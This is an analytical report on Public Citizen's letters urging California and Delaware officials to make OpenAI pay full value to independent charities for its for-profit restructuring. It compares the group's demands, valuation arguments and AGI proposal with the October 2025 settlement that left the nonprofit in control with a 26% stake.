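# Public Citizen's letters to the California Attorney General on OpenAI's for-profit conversion

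## What was OpenAI's nonprofit, and what power did California have over it?

Between January 2024 and September 2025, Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, sent six letters about OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to Rob Bonta, the Attorney General of California. Robert Weissman, the group's president and later its co-president, signed all six, and the last two also went to Kathy Jennings, the Attorney General of Delaware. OpenAI was legally a charity with a business subsidiary. Weissman argued that the business had taken control of the charity, and that the value the charity held should therefore go to other, independent charities. Whether he was right depends partly on the legal relationship between the charity and the business, and on what a state official can do about a charity that has stopped acting like one.

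### The charity and its company

OpenAI's founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. ("OpenAI Nonprofit") in Delaware in 2015. It was a 501(c)(3) organization, the federal tax category for charities, and it registered in California, where it did its work. The purpose it filed there was research to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its early years it relied on gifts of cash and computing power, as Weissman recounted in Marketplace's *With OpenAI seeking profits, activist seeks payback to the public* (2025).

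OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta answering a different group of critics, says the board recognized in 2018 that the cost of computing was outgrowing what donors would give. (GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier.) In 2019 the board created a for-profit company under the charity. By the time of Public Citizen's letters, that company was called OpenAI Global, LLC.

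OpenAI Nonprofit controlled the for-profit company through OpenAI GP LLC, a manager entity that it wholly owned and that had the power to govern the company. The nonprofit's control therefore did not depend on its share of the company's equity. That share was not public, but an outside critic did not need it to establish who controlled the company.

Investors also agreed in advance to a cap on their returns, and anything above it belonged to OpenAI Nonprofit. In the first round the cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. The company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, and OpenAI told investors that it might never make one.

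On paper, OpenAI Nonprofit was tiny. Weissman's January 2024 *Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI’s Nonprofit Status* put its publicly reported assets at about $18.5 million, while a sale of employee stock valued the for-profit company at $86 billion. Nearly all of the charity's wealth lay in its right to run the company and its claim on the company's profits. OpenAI similarly told Bonta that the nonprofit's main charitable assets were its equity stakes, one of them capped and the other a claim on whatever remained after the caps. It added that the nonprofit had received the capped stake in 2019 in exchange for assets it moved into the company, at a fair market value set by an independent valuation.

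In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its control to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within four days, and directors who had reportedly voted against him were leaving the board. Weissman told Marketplace that this episode started Public Citizen's correspondence.

### What the two states could do

A charity has no shareholders who can sue directors who fail in their duties, so the state attorney general does that instead. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

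Weissman built his legal case on *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County*, a 1953 decision of the California Supreme Court. By his account, the court ruled that a charitable corporation holds all its assets in trust for its declared purpose, as if each donor had written that condition into the gift. The assets can be transferred but must still serve that purpose, and if the charity dissolves, they must go to another charity with the same or similar purposes. OpenAI Nonprofit's articles of incorporation also restrict its assets. Christopher Lamerdin, a deputy attorney general in Bonta's office, cited clauses under which they are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", The Markup reported in *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*.

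Section 12598 of California's Government Code makes Bonta primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets, and lets him bring enforcement actions under many other statutes. If he finds that a charity has violated the supervision law, he can also suspend or revoke its registration. Under section 12588, he may investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes, and he can require people to testify under oath and hand over documents. These powers extend to charities formed outside California, because the code defines a "charitable corporation" to include a similar "foreign" corporation that does business or holds property in the state. Bonta's office relied on that definition in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, which lists OpenAI Nonprofit among the foreign corporations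 the office supervises.

Dissolution is a harder matter. In his first letter Weissman told Bonta that sections 6510 and 6511 of the Corporations Code authorized him to seek it, on the ground, among others, that a nonprofit has failed to carry out its purposes. The wording of section 6510 is stricter than his paraphrase. Liquidation must be "reasonably necessary", and the corporation must be one that "is failing and has continuously failed" in its purposes. The January 2024 letter rested mostly on events less than two months old, which is thin material for a continuous failure. (The section has another ground, persistent and pervasive mismanagement or abuse of authority by those in control, and Weissman cited that too.)

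Under section 6511, the attorney general can sue to dissolve a nonprofit corporation on his own information or on a private party's complaint, so a letter like Public Citizen's is a recognized way to prompt a suit. But the suit needs grounds such as fraud or a serious offence against the corporate or charity statutes. If the corporation could fix the problem itself, he must first give it written notice and 30 days to start doing so. A court may also order a remedy short of dissolution.

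A more basic problem, which the letters do not address, is that these two sections may not apply to OpenAI Nonprofit at all. They sit in Part 2 of California's nonprofit law, where section 5046 limits the word "corporation" to a "nonprofit public benefit corporation". That is California's name for a type of charity, and it is unrelated to the for-profit public benefit corporation, or PBC, that OpenAI's business later became. Section 5060 defines such a charity as a corporation organized under Part 2, or brought under it by a provision for corporations that already existed when the law changed in 1980. A Delaware corporation formed in 2015 seems to be neither, and section 5053 defines "foreign corporation" separately. On their plain text, then, the statutes behind Public Citizen's main demand cover only California charities. This is an inference from the definitions, not a court's ruling,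 and a judge might read them differently.

Delaware law offers a clearer route to dissolution. Under section 284 of Title 8 of the Delaware Code, the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, can revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers if the attorney general asks it to. The court can then appoint trustees or receivers to wind up the corporation and make any orders about its assets that it finds just. *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, Public Citizen's fifth letter, was the first to invoke this provision and the first addressed to Jennings. For most of 2024, Public Citizen was seeking dissolution in California, which had a weaker claim to order it.

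Bonta could still investigate, sue to protect the assets as a charitable trust, or threaten the registration, all without dissolving the nonprofit. It was unclear how far those powers extended over a Delaware charity. The groups that petitioned Bonta in April 2025 made arguments about whether California or Delaware law applied, and about the internal affairs doctrine, the rule that a corporation's home state governs its internal workings. OpenAI declined to respond to those arguments, saying in a footnote that the issues were "not profitably addressed in the current posture of productive cooperation" with the two offices. But it denied that it had breached any charitable trust.

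### The Blue Cross precedent

Weissman cited Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, as an example of what a state can require. In the 1990s, Blue Cross transferred its assets to a for-profit subsidiary. The state intervened and, according to Weissman, required the distribution of all the nonprofit assets, over $3.2 billion, to grant-making health care foundations. The Markup adds that two foundations received the money as stock, so the insurance business stayed in for-profit hands.

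The Blue Cross case loosely resembles OpenAI's, with a charity at the top and a company below it that holds the valuable property. Weissman himself told Marketplace that what OpenAI was doing was "not exactly" a conversion, and that perhaps no organization had ever taken the same path. OpenAI could also answer that the nonprofit was still in charge and had already received an equity stake in return for what the company took in 2019. If that is true, the Blue Cross remedy has nothing to correct until somebody removes the nonprofit's control or the profit cap. The analogy is much stronger against a plan to remove either one than against the structure as it stood in January 2024.

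Weissman also told Marketplace that for-profit successors had repaid the full value in every state where a Blue Cross plan converted. That claim looks too strong, because he cites for the California figure a 2004 report by the health advocacy group Community Catalyst with a subtitle about how states "Have Protected or Failed to Protect the Public Interest".

### Letters, plans and official steps

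OpenAI changed its plans twice while Public Citizen was sending the letters, so the group objected to different things at different times. The first three letters were about the structure OpenAI already had. The fourth and fifth responded to press reports of a conversion, and the sixth responded to a plan OpenAI had published the day before.

| Date | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2024 | Public Citizen | First letter, after Altman's dismissal and return |
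| 5 March 2024 | Public Citizen | Second letter, after co-founder Elon Musk sued OpenAI and news broke that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund |
| 6 June 2024 | Public Citizen | Third letter, after the heads of OpenAI's long-term safety team resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team |
| 30 September 2024 | Public Citizen | Fourth letter, five days after Reuters reported a plan to end nonprofit control |
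| 9 October 2024 | Delaware | Jennings opens her review |
| 6 December 2024 | California | Lamerdin asks OpenAI for its restructuring plan and the value of its assets |
| 17 December 2024 | Public Citizen | Fifth letter, after reports that the for-profit company would pay OpenAI's own nonprofit for its independence |
| 27 December 2024 | OpenAI | Publishes a plan to turn the for-profit company into a PBC, separate from the nonprofit |
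| 14 April 2025 | California | Declines to join Musk's lawsuit |
| 5 May 2025 | OpenAI | Reverses course: the nonprofit will keep control, but the profit cap will go |
| 11 September 2025 | OpenAI | Announces a $100 billion stake in the PBC for the nonprofit |
| 12 September 2025 | Public Citizen | Sixth letter, against the stake and the plan around it |
| 27–28 October 2025 | Both states | Agree not to object to the recapitalization, on conditions |

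OpenAI's December 2024 announcement was vaguer than "separate" suggests, and The Markup noted that the company stopped short of saying control would move. But the Delaware Department of Justice later described the original proposal as removing the nonprofit from oversight of the business, and Public Citizen understood it the same way in its September 2025 *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*.

Attorney General Bonta's office declined to join Musk's lawsuit without passing judgment on OpenAI, and continued its own inquiry. The office said Musk had not shown how his suit would serve the public and seemed to want the charitable assets for his own purposes, as Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Two months earlier, a group led by Musk had offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI. When Musk's side asked again, the office replied that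 there was no statutory basis for reconsidering, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

The dates suggest that the letters could have started that inquiry. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), dated 28 October, Bonta said his office had been investigating "over the last year and a half". That puts the start at roughly April 2024, between Public Citizen's second and third letters. The addressees may also point to a connection. Weissman sent both the second letter, *Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI’s Nonprofit Status*, and the third, *June 2024 Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General*, to Lamerdin as well as Bonta. Lamerdin signed the December 2024 request to OpenAI, so Public Citizen seems to have known by March 2024 which official to write to.

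But no official statement or news report credits the letters with prompting the investigation, and there were other possible causes. Musk had made much the same accusation, with far more publicity, in a suit filed days before the second letter. Bonta said the investigation was into OpenAI's "initial plan to restructure", not the events of November 2023 that had prompted Public Citizen to write. Since firm reports of such a plan date from September 2024, either his "year and a half" was imprecise or his office heard of the plan early. Jennings attributed her own review to news of the planned conversion and did not mention Public Citizen.

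Meta also wrote to Bonta in December 2024 to oppose the conversion, and in April 2025 more than 50 California labor and nonprofit organizations petitioned him, as KQED reported in *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. Public Citizen had written before either of them, and its letters reached an official who worked on the case. It may well have helped start the inquiry, but the public record does not show that it did.

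## What did Public Citizen ask the attorneys general to do?

Public Citizen would have accepted OpenAI becoming an independent for-profit company, as long as the company paid full value for its independence and the money went to charities separate from OpenAI. It did not ask the attorneys general to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all, Public Citizen rejected the plan the same day. It repeated that the company should spin off, pay the charitable sector fair market value and leave behind a nonprofit for the states to dissolve.

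### How the demands changed

In January 2024 Weissman asked Bonta to investigate whether the business controlled the nonprofit, and to seek dissolution if it did. He proposed that the company's investors then pay an amount equal to its value to endow one or more foundations for AI ethics and safety. That cause matched the nonprofit's purpose, as the law on dissolved charities required. In June 2024 Weissman asked for an inquiry into the nonprofit's value, including any claim it had on affiliated businesses such as the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that Altman had personally owned.

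At that stage, Public Citizen mostly treated payment as a consequence of a finding of misconduct. After Reuters reported in September 2024 that OpenAI itself wanted to convert, Public Citizen treated payment as a condition of the conversion. In its press release from the same day, *California Should Require OpenAI To Pay Back Nonprofit Sector* (2024), Weissman put the amount in the "tens of billions of dollars".

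OpenAI's December 2024 plan left the valuation to independent financial advisers. Weissman objected in Public Citizen's *OpenAI Restructuring Plan Must Require Payback of Assets’ Value to Independent Charity* that the attorneys general should set the amount themselves rather than rely on advisers OpenAI had selected.

By September 2025 OpenAI was offering the nonprofit a $100 billion stake along with continued control. Weissman urged both states to reject this "categorically" and dissolve the nonprofit. If they would not, he asked them to let the nonprofit survive but send the payment to one or more new, independent charities. Otherwise, he argued, the nonprofit would act as a corporate foundation that promoted the business. It would also probably be both the company's largest shareholder and its controller, so management would answer to almost nobody else. This fallback would have protected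 the money but left the board he considered captured in charge.

The main demand had also changed. In May 2025 Public Citizen wanted the company to become independent. In September Weissman wanted the nonprofit's controlling interest to pass to new charities, which would put the company under charitable control again. He did not explain how several charities would share control of an AI developer, or whether they could sell it. This affects the price, because the company owes something for control only if it is buying its independence.

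### Why the nonprofit should not be paid

Public Citizen insisted on compensation for the charity but opposed letting OpenAI's own nonprofit receive it. Weissman explained why in December 2024, when reports suggested that the company would pay the nonprofit.

One problem, Weissman argued, was that the nonprofit and the for-profit could not bargain at arm's length, with each side looking after only its own interests. A nonprofit giving up control should hold out for the highest price or refuse to sell. But investors in the latest funding round had reportedly required an end to nonprofit control, and the nonprofit must have agreed to that. Weissman concluded that it had given away its leverage before the talks began. He did not think an outside adjudicator paid by OpenAI would help.

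Weissman also saw a problem with Altman, who sat on the nonprofit's board and would run the independent company. He doubted that Altman could recuse himself, and thought Altman's closeness to the other directors would spoil the negotiation even if he did. Altman might also gain a large sum personally, since Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI was considering giving him 7% of the company, or roughly $10 billion. Altman reportedly denied this to staff, but Bret Taylor, the board's chair, confirmed that directors had discussed whether giving Altman equity would benefit "the company and our mission". Weissman replied that a nonprofit's directors owe their duty to the mission alone.

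The last reason was the form of payment. OpenAI was short of cash, so it would almost certainly pay in shares. A payment of $30 billion would be 20% of a $150 billion company, and the new investors were unlikely to want the nonprofit to hold that much with full rights. Weissman expected limits on voting and resale, or payment spread over several years. Shares with limits on voting or resale are worth less than their stated price, so someone would have to negotiate hard over the terms.

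This last point is a weaker reason to change the payee than the others, because a new charity would face the same restrictions. The new charity would also not exist yet, so someone would have to negotiate on its behalf. Weissman's later demand that the attorneys general set the price partly addressed this problem. The argument about Altman is the strongest of the three, since it holds even if every director acted in good faith.

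### What was the nonprofit worth?

Public Citizen's valuation started from the control premium, the extra amount a buyer pays for the power to run a company. In its *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta*, sent on 30 September 2024, Weissman put the normal premium at 20 to 30% of the enterprise's value. OpenAI was then raising money at a reported valuation of $150 billion, so the premium would be $30 billion to $45 billion. He used the bottom of that range and said the nonprofit's assets were worth "well north of $30 billion", because the company would also have to pay for removing the profit cap.

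The table applies the same percentages to the company's valuation at four dates. Public Citizen did this sum itself only for September 2024.

| Date | Company's reported valuation | 20–30% of that | Public Citizen's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $86 billion | $17–26 billion | None |
| September 2024 | $150 billion | $30–45 billion | Well over $30 billion, for control and the cap |
| May 2025 | $300 billion | $60–90 billion | Approaching $100 billion, for everything |
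| September 2025 | $500 billion | $100–150 billion | Perhaps more than $100 billion, for the cap alone |

Weissman did not show how he calculated the May 2025 figure, and said the value needed independent evaluation. The figure is roughly what the old formula gives at the new valuation, plus a small amount for the cap.

The formula is less reliable than it looks. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*, defined the control premium as what a buyer pays for control "versus just buying shares", and gave 20 to 30% as typical, with a high of 70%. So in an ordinary takeover the premium is a mark-up on the shares the bidder buys. If they trade at $100 and the bidder offers $125, the premium is 25%, and every shareholder who sells gets some of it.

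Weissman applied the percentage to the entire company and assigned the whole amount to one holder, whatever its stake, because the nonprofit's control did not depend on its share of the equity. But takeover percentages apply only to the shares a buyer acquires. A buyer who needed only half of a $150 billion company would pay a premium of $15 billion to $23 billion.

The $150 billion may also have already included some of the premium. Weissman noted that the new investment reportedly depended on OpenAI removing the profit cap, so investors were probably valuing the company as they expected it to be after conversion. If $150 billion was the value after conversion, a 20% premium implies that the company was worth $125 billion before it and that control was worth $25 billion. A 30% premium puts the value of control at about $35 billion. These corrections lower the estimate, but it remains in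 the tens of billions of dollars.

Weissman thought the true premium was higher than normal because OpenAI's new controllers could turn a company with a charitable mission towards profit, whereas an ordinary acquirer gains the power to manage a business differently. That seems right, but the higher premium overlaps with the payment for removing the cap. While the cap stands, much of the gain from pursuing very large profits goes to the nonprofit, and investors capture it only once the cap is gone. A normal premium is compatible with a payment for the cap, but charging extra for the switch to profit and then charging in full for the cap counts some of the same dollars twice.

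The September 2025 letter avoided this problem because by then the nonprofit was keeping control and giving up only the cap. Weissman now proposed that the nonprofit be paid at least the difference between $500 billion and what the company would be worth with the cap in place. That would be more than $100 billion if the capped company would be worth less than $400 billion.

This is a better test than the percentage because it measures what investors gain from the change. But Weissman had no figure for the capped company, and one would be hard to produce. Removing the cap moves future profits from the nonprofit to investors. It also makes money easier to raise, which enlarges the company. Weissman's "minimum" would give the nonprofit the gains from both. A seller with the power to refuse could reasonably ask for that, but it is more than the nonprofit lost.

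The nonprofit's loss depended on very large profits that might never come. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), from a coalition of California nonprofits and labor groups, describes the reported terms of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. Microsoft would take up to 75% of profits until it recovered its money, then 49% until it reached a cap of $92 billion, while the nonprofit got 2%. OpenAI would have to earn roughly $180 billion before Microsoft reached its cap, and the nonprofit would have collected only about $3 billion by then. The nonprofit's claim was worth little if OpenAI became only a successful software company, but an enormous amount if OpenAI built the technology it was aiming for. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, told Lovely that if such technology were five years away, the price "could be worth almost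 infinite amounts of money, conceivably".

Weissman was probably too generous to OpenAI in treating the $100 billion stake as payment for the cap alone. OpenAI had told Bonta in May that the nonprofit would exchange all its economic interests for shares in the new company, and those interests included the capped stake it had held since 2019. The payment for the cap was therefore less than $100 billion.

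The February 2025 bid of $97.4 billion from Musk's group was the closest thing to a market price. Musk had already asked both attorneys general to auction a stake in OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Public Citizen wanted officials to set the price, but an auction would have left it to bidders. OpenAI rejected the bid within days. It was then in talks with the Japanese investment group SoftBank at a valuation of up to $300 billion, Fortune (2025) reported, while SiliconANGLE cited $340 billion.

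The bid was 29 to 32% of those valuations, near the top of Public Citizen's 20 to 30% range. Musk's group was bidding for the nonprofit and everything it held, while Public Citizen's range covered control alone. Taken at face value, the bid therefore suggests that the formula was somewhat high. However, the bid was 62% of the $157 billion valuation from the last completed funding round, so the conclusion depends heavily on which valuation one uses.

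There are also reasons not to take Musk's bid at face value. OpenAI called it a "sham" and pointed to an Axios report that Musk would drop it if OpenAI gave up its conversion plan. Musk owned a competitor and might have paid extra to disrupt a rival. The financing was also uncertain. Reuters noted in BusinessWorld's *Musk-led group makes $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI* that he might have to sell Tesla stock or borrow against it. The bid suggested that $30 billion was a low price for the whole nonprofit, but it did not establish that $97.4 billion was the right one.

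### Who would own AGI?

Weissman also proposed in his September 2024 letter that any agreement on conversion settle in advance what would happen if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which was its stated aim. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Under Public Citizen's proposal, OpenAI would pay for an independent board of experts that answered to California's attorney general. The board would write a definition of AGI that it could measure new systems against. OpenAI would report to it twice a year on its progress, with some protection for trade secrets, and the board would give the public a short account and the attorney general a fuller one. If the board decided that OpenAI had reached AGI, OpenAI would at a minimum have to license the technology free of charge to California and the federal government,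 and both could relicense it to users who guaranteed its safe use. Weissman saw "a strong argument" for instead transferring the technology outright to the State of California, which would license it for humanity's benefit.

He admitted that this was "both unorthodox and complicated". The letter cited no statute that would let Bonta impose it. The legal theory was that a charity's assets must keep serving its purpose, and OpenAI had promised in its charter to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all. Bonta would have had to make these terms a condition of not opposing the conversion.

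OpenAI's own arrangements provided a firmer basis. In March 2024 Weissman pointed out that the deal with Microsoft left AGI to the nonprofit, and that the nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had achieved it. He feared that a board friendly to Microsoft would delay that finding, so he later wanted outside experts to make it. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to both attorneys general, also cites Altman's statement to the Senate in May 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

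The right to govern AGI was therefore arguably already a charitable asset, even though AGI did not exist. That supports leaving the right with the nonprofit or transferring it to a similar charity. The case for giving it to a state is weaker. An Internal Revenue Service rule that Weissman quoted in his first letter lets a dissolving charity's assets go to a state government for a public purpose, but the California guidance he cited alongside it mentions only transfers to another charity.

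The proposal also conflicted with the $150 billion valuation, much of which presumably reflected the chance that OpenAI would build AGI. The profit cap mattered mainly if OpenAI succeeded. If the company had to hand AGI to California, it would be worth much less, and so would the control premium and the cap. Public Citizen could hardly ask for both the technology and the full price of giving it up. In December 2024 Weissman still wanted the company to share AGI broadly, but his May 2025 statement and September 2025 letter did not mention it.

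### What other critics wanted

The coalition behind the April 2025 petition made the requests closest to Public Citizen's. Its January request, San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), had referred Bonta to Weissman's fourth letter. In April the coalition asked him to sue to halt the restructuring, value the nonprofit's assets with control included and the Musk bid as the minimum, and distribute all of them to charities fully independent of OpenAI. The petition was a formal step that would oblige Bonta to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025).

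The coalition's publicity went further. Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025) put the charitable assets at up to $300 billion, but that was the reported value of the entire company, and outside investors had a claim to much of it.

*Not for Private Gain*, whose signers included former OpenAI employees, law professors and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked for nearly the opposite of what Public Citizen wanted. It argued that the nonprofit must keep control of OpenAI because no sum could replace that control. OpenAI's charitable purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and control of a leading developer served that purpose in a way grants could not. The letter compared a sale to a nuclear safety charity giving up control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. The attorneys general would also lose their power to enforce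 the mission after a sale, since the public cannot sue the directors of a PBC for neglecting it.

This is a serious objection to Public Citizen's plan, because its new foundations could have funded a great deal of AI safety research but would have had no say over what OpenAI released. Public Citizen answered that the nonprofit had no real say either, and would do better to sell the control it wasn't using. The two groups disagreed mostly about whether anyone could fix the board. *Not for Private Gain* proposed removing directors who had compromised the decision to restructure, and giving the board its own staff, budget and expertise. Weissman had written in March 2024 that it was "very hard to imagine" any future board restoring the nonprofit purpose, because its members would remember what happened to the directors who tried. If he was right, the nonprofit would lose very little by selling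 control, but no later attorney general could undo the sale if he turned out to be wrong.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's lawyers replied to the coalition, not Public Citizen, on 15 May 2025, but much of the reply applies to both. They argued that the company needed far more capital to compete. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion, while OpenAI could not offer investors or employees ordinary shares. They said many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds, and that those who did invest had insisted on changes to the structure.

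Lovely pointed out in Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* that, according to Bloomberg, investors had offered more money than OpenAI could accept in its October 2024 round. Both accounts could be true, since a round can fill up even if many investors stay away. Either way, OpenAI was under pressure to restructure, because SoftBank could take back $10 billion of a $30 billion investment if the restructuring failed.

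OpenAI's need for capital explains why it wanted to drop the profit cap, but does not determine who should be paid or how much. Nor did it require ending nonprofit control, as OpenAI had just shown by agreeing to keep it. SoftBank's finance chief said of the revised plan that "nothing has really changed".

The lawyers made a stronger argument when they said that there was no sale or conversion, and so no reason to value a change of control "that will not occur". If the nonprofit really kept control, the company owed it no control premium, and so did not owe most of Public Citizen's $30 billion. The lawyers also dismissed the health care precedents, arguing that those cases relied on a statute about health facilities. That argument does not fit Blue Cross well, because the coalition dated the statute to 1996, three years after Blue Cross moved its business.

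The lawyers told Bonta that the nonprofit would receive a "substantial equity stake" in exchange for its economic interests and might become the best-resourced charity in history. They did not say how large the stake would be or how anyone would calculate it, and they left the question of the cap unanswered.

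## How did the October 2025 settlement compare with what Public Citizen asked for?

The settlement gave OpenAI's nonprofit a stake in the range Public Citizen had called for, but did not meet most of the group's other demands. The nonprofit survived, kept control of the company and received the stake itself.

"Settlement" is used loosely here, because neither attorney general had sued OpenAI over the restructuring and no court ruled on it. Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with OpenAI Nonprofit on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. Both agreed not to oppose the recapitalization, in which the nonprofit and the investors exchanged their interests in the capped-profit company for ordinary shares in a new one. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions that OpenAI made in return.

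The California Attorney General's MOU (2025) sends disputes about the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco and lets neither side end the agreement alone. OpenAI's consent to that court's jurisdiction is useful to California because it was unclear how far the state's ordinary powers extended over a Delaware charity. Bonta also reserved all his other rights.

### The new structure

The business became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns.

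Investors' profits are no longer capped, and every investor now holds ordinary stock that rises with the company's value. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit held a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, when the deal closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. It pays out only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That would make the company worth about $5 trillion even if it issued no new shares. OpenAI has not published how many shares the nonprofit would get. A tax filing valued the nonprofit's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, and its rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, at $26.8 billion. The New York Times obtained the filing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest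 US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report.

The nonprofit's control now depends on its Class N stock, a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and the power to remove them. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or issue more Class N stock. The nonprofit had more control before, when its manager entity could govern the company directly. Not For Private Gain called the change a "significant downgrade."

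Other shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow the ownership at closing, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to agree to dismiss a director against the nonprofit's wishes, so Microsoft could block a dismissal by withholding its votes.

### Remedy by remedy

| What Public Citizen asked for | What happened |
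|---|---|
| Dissolve the nonprofit | It continues as the OpenAI Foundation |
| Pay one or more independent charities | The nonprofit received the stake and the warrant |
| Make the company buy its independence or, from September 2025, pass control to new charities | The nonprofit kept control, so nobody paid for it |
| Have the attorneys general set the price | California relied on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were fair; Delaware hired a financial adviser |
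| Pay at least what investors gained from removing the cap | Nobody has published the figures needed to check |
| License AGI to governments, or transfer it to California | The public got no right to AGI |

The states could have changed the recipient without dissolving anything, as Weissman had suggested in his last letter. The Delaware Department of Justice did not mention that option when it announced the deal. One of Jennings's aims was to enable the nonprofit to "sustain its mission far into the future", which assumes that the nonprofit was the right recipient. The states would have needed a reason to send a charity's property elsewhere, such as a finding that its directors had breached their duties, and neither state announced one.

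Weissman had wanted experts to judge whether OpenAI had built AGI. The nearest equivalents in the settlement are reporting duties. The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter. The office can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review certain major transactions, such as a change of control.

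OpenAI's contract with Microsoft does include a panel of that kind. If OpenAI declares it has reached AGI, independent experts must verify the claim, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Their finding can end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise lasts through 2030. The finding gives the public nothing, and Microsoft keeps some commercial rights to OpenAI's products through 2032 even after AGI.

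The old contract had excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights, so the nonprofit could choose not to commercialize it. On this point, the outcome was further from Public Citizen's position than the structure Public Citizen had complained about. Not For Private Gain called the change "a poignant loss", though it acknowledged that nonprofit control of AGI would be hard to reconcile with selling shares to the public.

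### Was the price fair?

The nonprofit did much better in the October settlement than it would have under OpenAI's first plan: it received a larger share of the company and gave up less control. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that its stake under the first plan would be about $30 billion, or 9 to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. The nonprofit would also have lost control of the company under that plan.

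Weissman's September test required the payment for the cap to at least equal the amount that removing it added to the company's $500 billion value. The $130 billion also covered the equity the nonprofit already held and gave up, which Reuters had put at about 2% in 2023. That would be $10 billion at the new valuation, leaving $120 billion plus the warrant as payment for the cap. Ignoring the warrant, the deal passes the test if the company would have been worth at least $380 billion with the cap still in place. Outsiders cannot tell whether it would have been, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps.

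Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. By that measure, a 26% stake is a large loss. But his argument depends on OpenAI earning far more than the caps on investors' returns, because investors were due nearly all the profits below those caps.

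The two states' documents do little to settle whether the price was fair. Jennings listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among her aims and retained the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent adviser. Her announcement is evidence that Moelis analyzed the deal for the state. But it includes no valuation and none of Moelis's conclusions, so it is not evidence that the bank found the price fair.

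California's MOU does not mention the 26% stake or the warrant, and gives no value for what the nonprofit received. In paragraph 22, Bonta's office agrees not to object "in reliance on" OpenAI's representations, including that the deal is "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. In paragraph 28, the office adds that it knows of no contrary facts and is "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI provided. California therefore accepted OpenAI's own finding that the deal was fair. The MOU refers to advisers on Bonta's side, who may have checked the numbers, but the office did not endorse a valuation.

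OpenAI says independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. When the deal closed, seven of that board's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the PBC's board. That was close to the negotiation Weissman had warned about in December 2024, with much the same people on both sides and advisers paid by OpenAI.

Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a Fortune commentary, went further, writing that "no independent appraiser" had confirmed fair value. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition behind the April 2025 petition, and cited no document for the claim. Moelis or the board's advisers may have given an opinion in private. The evidence supports a narrower criticism, that neither state published an independent valuation when it allowed the deal. Aguilar and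 Bracy warned that a court or regulator could therefore still require OpenAI to transfer more equity.

### What the states obtained instead

Bonta and Jennings used much of their leverage to get commitments on safety, which Public Citizen had raised mainly as evidence that the nonprofit had failed. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary PBC would have to balance the two.

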